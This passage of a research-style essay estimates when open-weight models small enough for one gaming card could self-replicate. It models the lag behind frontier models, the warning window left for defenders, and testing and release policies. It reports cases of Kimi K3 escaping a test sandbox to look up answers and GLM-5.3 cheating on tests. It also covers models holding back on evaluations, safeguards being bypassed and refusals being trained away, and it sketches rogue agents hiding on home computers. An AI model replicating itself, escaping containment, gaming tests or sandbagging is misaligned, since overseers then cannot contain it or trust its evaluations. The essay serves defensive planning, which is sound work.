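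Size also affects how long a model takes to transfer. Home connections often run at 20 to 500 megabits per second, according to Chen and colleagues. At those speeds, the 14.6 GB file of a 27-billion-parameter model would take between four minutes and just over an hour and a half, whereas GLM-5.2 would take between two hours and two days.

### How many machines there are

The number of suitable home computers is very uncertain. If there are 100 million gaming computers and 2 per cent have a card with at least 24 GB, two million machines could run a 27-billion-parameter model. Both inputs are assumptions, and the true share could easily be half or double. Including computers like Apple's, whose processor and graphics share one large memory, would raise the total.

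An agent could hold far fewer than that without being noticed. The estimate needs three more factors:

machines held = suitable machines × share online × share it can break into × share whose owners don't notice

If half of the two million are online, the agent can break into one in a hundred of those, and half of the affected owners notice nothing for a week, 5,000 remain. At a break-in rate of one in a thousand, 500 remain. The break-in rate is probably the most important factor, and it is the least certain because Palisade and the Toronto team chose targets with known weaknesses.

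Owners have some chance of noticing a model running on their card. The model and its context fill most of the card's memory, so a game would run badly or not at all. Knoop and Holtmann measured the RTX 5090 drawing around 300 to 390 watts with long prompts. At 306 watts, a card running continuously uses about 7 kWh a day, which costs roughly $26 a month at the US price they assume and more than twice that in much of Europe.

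None of this limits someone who launches an agent on their own computer, because they already have the one machine they need. The number of machines matters for how far the agent could spread afterwards.

### The argument over computing power

Ngo, Greenblatt and Wijk disagreed about this in the 2024 forum thread, though mostly about larger models on servers. Ngo expected rogue agents to become easier to find as they grew, and thought defenders could stop them from paying for computing power, even if they couldn't stop the crimes that might raise the money. Greenblatt doubted that defenders could do this. He replied that governments would have to control who buys or rents servers with eight data-centre chips to cut off the legitimate supply, which he thought could be quite difficult.

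Wijk argued that even if the United States and its allies confiscated or bought up gaming cards, other countries might choose laxer rules. He also expected agents organised into dozens or hundreds of separate groups to be as hard to eliminate as insurgencies and hacker networks have been. But he thought the agents' position would worsen over time as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully.

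The memory arithmetic supports both Ngo's view that defenders can keep rogue agents small and Wijk's that they can't get rid of every one. An agent that needs 14 linked cards or a rack of servers has to obtain scarce hardware, and its machines exchange a lot of data. A rough calculation in the same thread found that even a 1 GB per second connection, at least 16 times faster than the home connections described above, was borderline for a model of several terabytes. An agent that fits on one card doesn't need such a connection, and if its owner already has the card, there is nothing to buy. Controls on payment would do little to stop that agent from running, though they could still keep it from growing.

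### Would a rogue agent use home computers at all?

A replicating agent might do better on rented servers. They have fast connections and more memory, and they can run a large open-weight model months before a small model of comparable ability exists. They are also fairly cheap. Chen and colleagues price an RTX 5090 at $0.56 an hour, or about $13 a day. Fourteen of them, enough to run GLM-5.2, would cost about $190 a day. A person launching an agent could afford that for a while, and a competent agent might earn it.

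The objection is right about which machines an agent could use first. If it holds, the risk begins when any open-weight model crosses the replication threshold, and people who want defences ready before then should plan around the shorter lag for large models. The later date, when a consumer-sized model crosses the threshold, still matters because from then on server rental companies can no longer shut the agent down by closing its account.

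Rented cards aren't always in a data centre, either. Knoop and Holtmann ran their tests on consumer cards rented through a marketplace that connects private owners with customers. The marketplace can end the rental and the owner can unplug the machine, but they might not know what the card is running.

A different objection is that an agent might spread without copying any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay prompted by the popularity of an open-source agent called OpenClaw, points out that one such agent differs from another by about 50 KB of text, which contains its instructions and memories. The essay describes how an agent could copy those files to a new server, download the public harness, and keep running by sending prompts to a commercial model. The text is nearly 300,000 times smaller than a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and the server needs no GPU. AISI's *RepliBench*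 also covers this case.

Such an agent does not meet the threshold proposed earlier, which requires a copy of the model, but it could appear sooner than one that does. The essay compares the likely harm, from scams, spam and wasted computing power, to that of computer viruses. Its author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 per cent, mainly because few models could then keep an agent going for long, and the companies running those models could refuse to serve the agent. One commenter added that the models were expensive to use and that, in his experience, OpenClaw kept asking for permission. Another warned that a crackdown that removed most but not all of the agents would select for those hardest to remove, much as antibiotics can select for resistant bacteria.

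For this kind of agent, the warning window measures how long it will depend on a few frontier models, whose companies can cut off its access. Once an open-weight model is good enough, the agent can switch to any company that hosts that model, and once a consumer-sized model is good enough, the agent can run it on a gaming computer.

One such computer could serve many agents. Batching works much better within a single card than across homes, because the card reads the weights once for the whole batch. Knoop and Holtmann ran an 8-billion-parameter model with short contexts on one RTX 5090 and got 28 tokens per second for each of 64 simultaneous users. A 27-billion-parameter model would support fewer, but the Toronto worm already relied on a similar arrangement.

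## Turning the threshold and the lag into dates

One gaming computer can probably host a consumer-sized agent, so the remaining question is when such an agent will be good enough to replicate. With a replication threshold and a lag, the estimate takes two sums:

local date = frontier crossing date + lag

usable window = lag − time to notice − time to respond

The local date is when a consumer-sized model crosses the threshold. The usable window comes out in months, and it can be negative.

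### A worked example

Suppose a frontier model crosses the threshold on 1 March 2026, people outside the company find out two months later, and defenders then need nine months to put a response in place. They would be ready on 1 February 2027. The crossing date is hypothetical, because no published test has shown a model crossing a threshold as strict as the one proposed earlier. Lags of 6 and 12 months are the ends of the range that best fits the evidence. A 24-month lag allows for the possibility that long unsupervised work is much harder for small models than their benchmark scores suggest.

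| Lag | Local date | Response ready | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 September 2026 | 1 February 2027 | −5 months |
| 12 months | 1 March 2027 | 1 February 2027 | 1 month |
| 24 months | 1 March 2028 | 1 February 2027 | 13 months |

With a 6-month lag, people can run the agent at home five months before the response is ready. Faster detection wouldn't fix this, because the response alone takes longer than the lag. The latest date defenders can start is the local date minus the response time. Here that is 1 December 2025, three months before the frontier model crosses the threshold. With a 12-month lag, they could wait until 1 June 2026.

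A one-month change in the lag, the time to notice the crossing, or the time to respond changes the usable window by one month, so the input that could be furthest wrong matters most. Moving the lag from 6 to 24 months changes the window by 18 months. Moving the time to notice from zero to six months, or the time to respond from six to twelve, changes it by six. The lag therefore has the largest effect on the estimate, but defenders can do little about it. They have more control over how quickly they respond. Cutting the response time from nine months to five adds four months to the window, while noticing the crossing immediately instead of after two months adds two.

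### When nobody knows the crossing date

Testers are more likely to have a range of dates than a single one. Suppose they publish results on 1 May 2026 showing that a model is past the threshold, but it could have crossed at any time since 1 January. The response is still ready on 1 February 2027. The usable window in months is then:

| Actual crossing date | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
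|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | −7 | −1 | 11 |
| 1 March 2026 | −5 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 May 2026 | −3 | 3 | 15 |

The average window is a poor basis for planning because it doesn't show how often defenders would be late. If all nine combinations were equally likely, the average window would be three months, and defenders would be late in four of them. If defenders knew the crossing date was 1 March, the average would still be three months, but they would be late in only one case out of three.

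Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index since September 2024. Its trend line stood at 158.2 in early March 2026, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 155.4 to 162.6 for the next leading model. At 14 points a year, the interval extends about two and a half months of progress below the trend line and nearly four months above it. Nobody knows what score a model needs in order to replicate, but even someone who did could predict when the frontier would reach it only to within two to four months.

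Time horizons don't give a much better date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is nearly five months of progress if horizons double every four months. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, which would mean the threshold is crossed about one and a half to two months earlier.

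Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the calendar date of crossing the threshold more than the length of the warning window. If the tasks take people longer than METR assumed, the frontier model and the small model both have longer horizons than it calculated. Both would have crossed the threshold earlier by a similar amount, so the lag between them would stay about the same.

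### How far ahead the frontier will be

By the time a small model crosses the threshold, frontier models will have moved on. If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the frontier's horizon will be longer by a factor of

lead = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a lag of 6, 12 or 24 months would put the frontier's time horizon at about 2.8, 8 or 64 times that of consumer-GPU models. If replication required an eight-hour horizon, the frontier would be at about 23 hours, 64 hours (eight working days) or 512 hours (about three months of working days) when models on home computers reached eight hours.

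Something similar has already happened on Epoch AI's index. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the small models that Palisade tested, scored 145.0 in April 2026, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro from just over a year earlier. By then the leading model was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6. The 13.6-point gap between Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-5.4 Pro is about as large as the gap between o1-mini and GPT-5.

The factor of 64 is very uncertain. If the doubling time were 10 per cent shorter or longer, the factor would be roughly 100 or 44. Multiplying the time horizon by a given amount also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than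 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The trend also comes mainly from tasks that a computer can score. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and models did worse where the work required judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Replication involves both kinds of work. A program can check whether a copy is running, but staying unnoticed for a week depends partly on judgment.

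Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His critique uses little data from Anthropic, where METR has found progress speeding up. The estimated doubling time could be too short or too long, and two years is a long time to extrapolate it.

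Even a large lead would not protect anyone by itself, because a small model that can break into a neglected home computer can still do so after a far better model appears in a data centre. The better model helps only if somebody uses it to find the flaws, software companies fix them and owners install the fixes. The nine months in the example already include the time these steps take.

Defenders may also be unable to use the lead. In one cybersecurity test run by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 0 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 per cent, while the open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 79 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* notes that the two closed models declined some tasks, which probably explains their scores. Defenders and attackers without special access might therefore get more help from the open-weight model.

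### What could close the window early

A thief could immediately run a stolen frontier model on rented servers, but not on a consumer graphics card. The cost of training is much of the reason so few organizations have such models. Thompson argues in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that protecting models from theft is crucial if only big ones have advanced abilities, since running a stolen model avoids that cost. The thief could also use the model to generate unlimited training data for a small one, without a provider monitoring it.

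An open release of a near-frontier model makes the same thing possible legally. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The leading open-weight models that Tom's Hardware listed in October have between 320 billion and 2.8 trillion weights. Even the smallest would need about six RTX 5090s at 4 bits per weight, so releases like these speed up progress in small models mostly by giving the developers of those models something better to learn from.

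Training a small model on a large one's outputs can work very quickly. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. It also trained a consumer-sized Qwen model on R1's answers, and Epoch AI's data date that model to 22 January. Epoch AI reports that it scored 62 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 47 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size from four months earlier. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 60 per cent in September 2024, so the small model was about four months behind on that test. Nine days after DeepSeek's small model, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere got almost the same score by training a model of that size on only about 1,000 worked solutions. However, learning to answer questions is easier than learning to carry out long tasks, and an agent might need far more examples.

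The window can also close because somebody gets more out of weights that are already public. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 as an ordinary model that answers without a long stretch of reasoning first. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, describe how they turned it into a reasoning model 13 months later. Hermes 4 scored 81.9 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition when it reasoned first and 11.4 per cent when it didn't. On GPQA Diamond the scores were 70.6 and 39.4 per cent. (The lower scores come from Hermes 4 with its reasoning switched off, not from the original Llama.)

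When Meta published the weights in July 2024, the best GPQA Diamond score in Epoch AI's data was 54 per cent, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With further training, the same weights could score 17 points higher. The two tests may have differed in their details, but so large a gap is hard to explain that way. No test at the time of release would have revealed this ability, partly because some of the later training material came from DeepSeek R1, which did not yet exist.

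Training Hermes 4 took 71,616 GPU-hours, or just over two weeks on the team's 192 data-centre chips. Most individuals couldn't do this, but a small company could. The training also made the model less likely to refuse requests. On a test where higher scores mostly mean fewer refusals, Hermes 4 scored 57.1, compared with 21.7 for the original Llama.

The local date is therefore when a developer releases a new small model that crosses the threshold or when somebody trains or equips an old one to cross it, whichever comes first. An old model could still cross it after developers stopped releasing new ones, because the old files remain available. Some models may have little untapped ability, though. Teknium and colleagues also trained a version of the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, and it scored 55 per cent on the mathematics competition, well below the 78 per cent of Qwen's own reasoning version.

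The window would also shorten if frontier and small models both improved faster. Suppose small models are 14 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index and both gain 14 points a year, so the lag is 12 months. If both start gaining 28 points a year, the lag falls to 6 months, and the usable window in the example falls from one month to minus five. If only the frontier speeds up to 28 points a year, the lag grows instead. Whatever level the frontier reaches a year after the change, small models would reach two years later.

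Some evidence suggests that progress at the frontier has sped up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and the estimate covers only well-defined tasks. The window depends more on whether the makers of small models are also speeding up, which METR's estimate doesn't cover.

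### What could keep it open longer

The developers of small models could stop publishing their weights. Most of the strongest consumer-sized models in 2026 came from Alibaba's Qwen team, so its decision would matter, but its withdrawal alone might cause only a short delay. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which also fits on one card, scored 142.4 on Epoch AI's index in April, 2.6 points below Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The frontier advances that far in a little over two months, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. A longer delay would require nearly every capable developer to stop publishing weights.

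Replication might also depend on something that small models are bad at. Hermes 4 offers a useful comparison because Teknium and colleagues gave similar training to models of three sizes:

| Test | 405 billion weights | 70 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 96.2% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics competition, 2024 | 81.9% | 73.5% | 55.4% |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 25.8% | 17.9% | 5.5% |

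The smallest model was nearly as good as the largest at the easier mathematics but recalled only about a fifth as many facts. It also started from a different original model, which may explain some of the difference. Poor recall would hinder an agent that has to remember obscure details of the software it attacks, and in Palisade's experiment small models were furthest behind at breaking in. But an agent can look facts up, as the Toronto worm did, so poor recall probably delays replication less than poor judgment over a long task would.

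Scarce GPU memory would have a smaller effect on the date. With Epoch AI's allowances for text and other software, a 48 GB card would hold a model of about 70 billion weights. If a shortage kept makers from selling cards with more memory, larger models would take longer to reach home computers. But small models have improved quickly without needing more memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts Qwen3.6-27B, at 15 GB, within one point of a DeepSeek model that needs 80.8 GB even after heavier quantization. Fewer people could afford to run a replicating agent if cards were expensive, but people who already own a suitable card wouldn't have to wait.

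### Starts that outsiders can't see

A frontier model could cross the threshold months before anyone outside its developer could find out. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its report on 5 November. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the data included test scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. The public had to wait at least 85 days for anything METR learned on the first day. Some of what METR learned never reached the public, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to take out most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

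METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so its report is no evidence that any of these models could replicate. But a company could similarly hold back a model that can replicate, in which case the example's allowance of two months to notice it would be optimistic.

People who track only public models can also misjudge how fast the frontier is moving. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and was otherwise steady. The general speed-up shows only when internal models are included. METR's quarterly review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models, so even a good independent series of tests can miss the start of the window.

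Releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what it can do. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, so an outsider who tests Fable's hacking ability may learn more about its safeguards than its ability. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the early version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and that a further model remained internal.

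Secrecy also affects which date to add the lag to. Suppose a model crosses the threshold privately on 1 March 2026 and its developer releases it on 1 June. Most published lags are measured between public releases, so a 12-month lag gives a local date of 1 June 2027. Adding the lag to the private crossing date would give 1 March 2027, three months too early. The warning window is 15 months, but outsiders don't know about the crossing for the first three. If they then need nine months to respond, the usable window is three months.

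This assumes that the makers of small models can't catch up until the frontier model is public, for example because they need its outputs for training. If they can catch up independently, or by learning from a rival's model, the small model might arrive 12 months after the private crossing. The three hidden months would then be subtracted from the time available, leaving no usable window.

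## Using the window in safety evaluations and release decisions

Evaluators can lengthen the usable window by warning defenders before a frontier model crosses the replication threshold. In the worked example, defenders who needed nine months to respond and faced a six-month lag had to start three months before the model crossed the threshold. They can do that only if testers have already agreed on a lower score that triggers the response.

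### A testing procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. Several organisations already do parts of it, but none appears to do all of it for replication.

1. Test every new frontier model on the replication task before release, including easier versions of the task, so that scores start rising well before the threshold.
2. Publish the date, the score and the number of attempts within a month.
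3. Run the same task on every new consumer-sized model, quantized to fit a real consumer card and using the best available harness.
4. Recalculate the lag whenever a small model reaches a score that a frontier model reached earlier.
5. Announce in advance which score will trigger which action.

AISI already runs the same cyber tests on open-weight and closed models, and Palisade has once run the same replication tests on both. Epoch AI regularly updates its estimate of how far open-weight models of any size lag behind the frontier, but it hasn't updated its estimate for consumer GPUs since August 2025.

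CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of how to test published weights. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, since a version hosted by another company might give different results, and repeated two of the developer's tests to check that its installation worked. To put models on one scale it used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

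odds ratio = 10^(lead ÷ 400)

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it 91 per cent of the time. CAISI then looked for closed models at the same level as GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on cyber tasks. The same method would work for a replication test with easy and hard versions.

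Testing a small model this way is affordable. A successful attempt at the proposed task keeps three machines running for a week, so 50 attempts take at most about 1,050 card-days, or roughly $14,000 at the rental price given earlier. Preparing the target computers would probably cost more. Frontier models are harder to test because outsiders don't have the weights. Either the developer runs the full test, or every model has to install the same stand-in instead of its own weights.

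### A schedule with numbers

The trigger has to come early enough for defenders to finish responding before consumer-GPU models catch up. If publication takes one month, the response takes nine and the lag is six, the trigger has to come at least four months before the frontier crossing (1 + 9 − 6).

To choose a trigger score that gives four months' warning, testers have to guess how fast scores will rise. Palisade's results offer a rough guide. The odds that a Claude model produced a working copy rose about seventyfold in the nine months from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, an average of 1.6-fold a month. At that rate, a model four months short of a 50 per cent success rate would succeed 13 per cent of the time. But most of the rise came in the last three months, when the odds grew 2.8-fold a month, and at that pace the model would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time. A trigger at 10 per cent would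 therefore give about two to five months' warning before a model reached 50 per cent.

With 50 attempts, the rule should be three successes, not five. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would get at least three successes 89 per cent of the time, but would fall short of five 43 per cent of the time. A hypothetical schedule might then look like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | A frontier model succeeds in 3 of 50 attempts in private testing |
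| 1 March 2027 | Testers publish the result and defenders start work |
| 1 June 2027 | A frontier model reaches 50 per cent, which opens the warning window |
| 1 August 2027 | A consumer-sized model reaches the trigger score, six months after the frontier |
| 1 December 2027 | A consumer-sized model reaches 50 per cent, and the response is ready |

If the testers had waited for the crossing itself, they would have published on 1 July 2027 and the response would have been ready on 1 April 2028, four months late.

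The August result is useful because it measures the lag on the right task before the small model becomes dangerous. If a small model had reached the trigger in May instead, the measured lag would be three months and the projected local date would be 1 September. Defenders would then know four months ahead that they would be late, and could prioritize the quickest measures. The projection would be rough, since the lag in Palisade's data ranged from two to eleven months depending on the success rate.

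Each score should have an action attached to it. When a frontier model reaches the trigger, its developer could tighten security and give defenders early access. When a consumer-sized model reaches it, the makers of small models could start sending new models to outside testers before publishing them. If a model scored 50 per cent, they would withhold its weights. Developers should agree on these actions beforehand. By the time a model reaches the score, its developer has paid for the training and probably announced a release, and can always find some reason to doubt the test.

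### How the tests could mislead

Testers can miss an ability that a model has. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If one in ten is its true rate, a tester who ran three attempts would have had a 73 per cent chance of seeing no complete attack. Scores can also depend on the prompt. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics without a prompt supplied by its developer, Z.ai.

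If testers elicit the frontier model weakly, they will estimate that the window opened later than it did. Weak elicitation of the small model has the same effect on the estimated closing date, so the window seems to stay open for longer. If testers underestimate both models equally, the estimated lag may be about right, but both dates will be too late.

Tests that have become too easy make the lag disappear. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model announced two months earlier, show this clearly:

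| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on known browser flaws) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Someone who looked only at the first three rows would conclude that the open-weight model had caught up. A test on which every model scores zero is just as uninformative, so the replication test needs versions of varying difficulty, from surviving an hour on an unprotected machine to surviving weeks on a monitored one.

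A model may also cheat. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that, in a test of defensive skills, Kimi K3 found it could still send requests to the internet and looked up the benchmark's answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar behaviour by GLM-5.2's successor in tests by the company Irregular. Cheating raises a model's score, but a model may also recognise a test and hold back, which lowers it. Replication is fairly hard to fake, because testers can inspect the target machine for a running copy. Holding back is harder to detect. Testers can look for hidden ability by retraining the model, which anyone can do with an open-weight model but only the developer can do fully with a closed one.

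The Kimi K3 case also shows how dangerous a replication test could be. The testers had blocked incoming connections but not outgoing ones. This mistake spoiled a score in their test, but in a replication test it could put a working copy of the model on somebody else's computer.

Results can also come out too late to be useful. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but published the figure in July 2026, at least nine months after the last of those models came out. The schedule above allows only nine months for the entire response. Testers have reason to be cautious about publishing, since thieves could use a report that a model can replicate to choose which model to steal. Testers could publish the date and score and keep the methods private.

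### What staged access and security can buy

A developer that keeps a model closed can release it in stages, starting with people who will use it for defence. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously from start to finish. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the defenders who got early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider comparable to Mythos Preview. If they are right, staged access gave defenders a lead of four to five months.

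They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution was justified. Other measurements put GLM-5.3 somewhat lower. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, place it level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. Mythos Preview did not yet exist 6 to 7 months before August, so the head start may have been longer than Anthropic's dates suggest, although vulnerabilities found in that time still have to be fixed before anyone is protected.

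Staged access also lets a company see what its customers are doing. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Staged access may also slow imitators, because fewer people can collect a model's answers and train another model on them. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team, of doing this to Claude on a large scale. If small models depend heavily on such copying, restricting access to a frontier model could lengthen the lag, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

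None of this helps if someone steals the weights, though a frontier model's size can slow the theft. Suppose the weights take up 5 terabytes and the data centre limits unchecked outgoing data to 50 GB a day. A thief, or an agent trying to copy itself out, would need 100 days. A 20 GB consumer-sized model could leave in less than a day, so this defence works only for frontier-sized models.

Delaying one model helps little if rivals don't wait, because the first release by any developer ends the delay. For example, three developers might each be able to publish a small model capable of replicating, the first in January, the second in March and the third in June. If only the first holds back, everyone gains two months, and if the second does too, they gain five. The same applies to closed models, because rivals could train on the answers of whichever one becomes widely available first. A delay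 by a single developer helps most when that developer is far ahead or when others follow its example.

### Why an open release is permanent

A developer can publish withheld weights later, but it can't undo a release. The hosting site can delete the file, which would stop some people from finding it, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them. AISI points out that the developer also loses monitoring, control over users and the chance to improve safeguards when somebody gets around them. People may later bring out abilities that tests at release missed, as the Hermes 4 example showed.

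Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. For a model that fits on one gaming card, they have to apply before the model is published, because afterward its users need no further supplies from anyone.

The most a cautious developer can do is test a model before publishing its weights. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety publicly as the reason for such a delay (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

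The two-week delay is a useful precedent, but it is short. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 34 days after Z.ai announced the model. The strengthened safeguards also did little. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests using simple techniques that all failed against Claude with its safeguards on. A delay long enough for outside testers to finish would make more sense. The British and American institutes showed this is feasible when they published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

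### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testing a model only as released misses what other people could turn it into. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate this by fine-tuning the model for harmful uses themselves. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had expert staff and millions of dollars for further training.

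They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 competition hacking puzzles and tested it on harder, professional ones. The model had a terminal and a web browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions. Training improved its score by less than the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on the professional puzzles, and all the models scored zero on simulated networks unless they received hints. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as losing track of time, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. Other methods, including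 letting the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

Repeated attempts could partly make up for this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles. An attacker searching code in private might accept that many failures, but they would probably expose an attacker working on live systems. A replicating agent would face the same risk of detection.

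The training helped more in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use the browser better. It still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. Another open-weight model already scored at or near the released version's level on most of those tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI released both gpt-oss models.

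The study was unusually thorough for an open release, but it provides little evidence about replication. The researchers tested only the larger model, which has about 120 billion weights, and not the 20-billion one that fits on a gaming card. This was a reasonable way to find an upper limit, since the larger model was more capable. They also left out self-improvement, the risk category closest to replication, because they judged that gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and that further training was unlikely to change this much.

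That second reason looks weaker a year later. Z.ai says on its release page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to later training. About two months after GLM-5.2 came out, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its scores on benchmarks of building attacks, and Z.ai writes that these skills grew faster than it expected. Z.ai may have spent far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined, but a small gain from one round of training still can't show that a model can't be improved further.

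Baseline capability has also risen. The 2025 models scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks, whereas Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps on AISI's in July 2026. The networks were different, but Wallace and colleagues had warned that small open models might reach High if progress continued.

### Does one more release matter?

OpenAI's decision rested partly on marginal risk, meaning the harm a release enables beyond what people can already do. By this reasoning, withholding a model deprives honest users and barely hinders criminals if an equally capable one is already public. The argument holds once several consumer-sized models can replicate, because withholding the next one would then achieve little.

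Comparing a new model with the best public one works less well as a rule for every release. Suppose the best public model succeeds on the replication test 20 per cent of the time, and developers agree not to publish a model that beats the best public one by more than five percentage points. After six releases, each five points better than the last, the best public model succeeds half the time, and every developer has kept to the rule. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of small increases doesn't make open models dangerous.

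Measurement error makes the problem worse. A tester needs about 1,600 attempts per model to detect a five-point difference in success rates around 50 per cent with reasonable reliability. With the 50 attempts proposed earlier, the tester would usually find no clear difference between one release and the next. An absolute limit avoids this because testers compare each model with a fixed score instead of with its predecessor.

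The result also depends on which existing models count as equivalent. A new 27-billion-parameter model that only matches GLM-5.2 adds nothing to what people with a rack of servers can do, but it may be the first model that capable to run on a gaming computer. Developers of small models should therefore compare each one with existing models that run on the same hardware. Otherwise, the marginal-risk argument would allow the release that closes the warning window.

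The comparison is also unfair because OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but tested its open-weight rivals as they were. The researchers point out that this underestimates the rivals, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. A fair comparison would give both extra training, but most developers of small models couldn't afford that.

### The case for open weights

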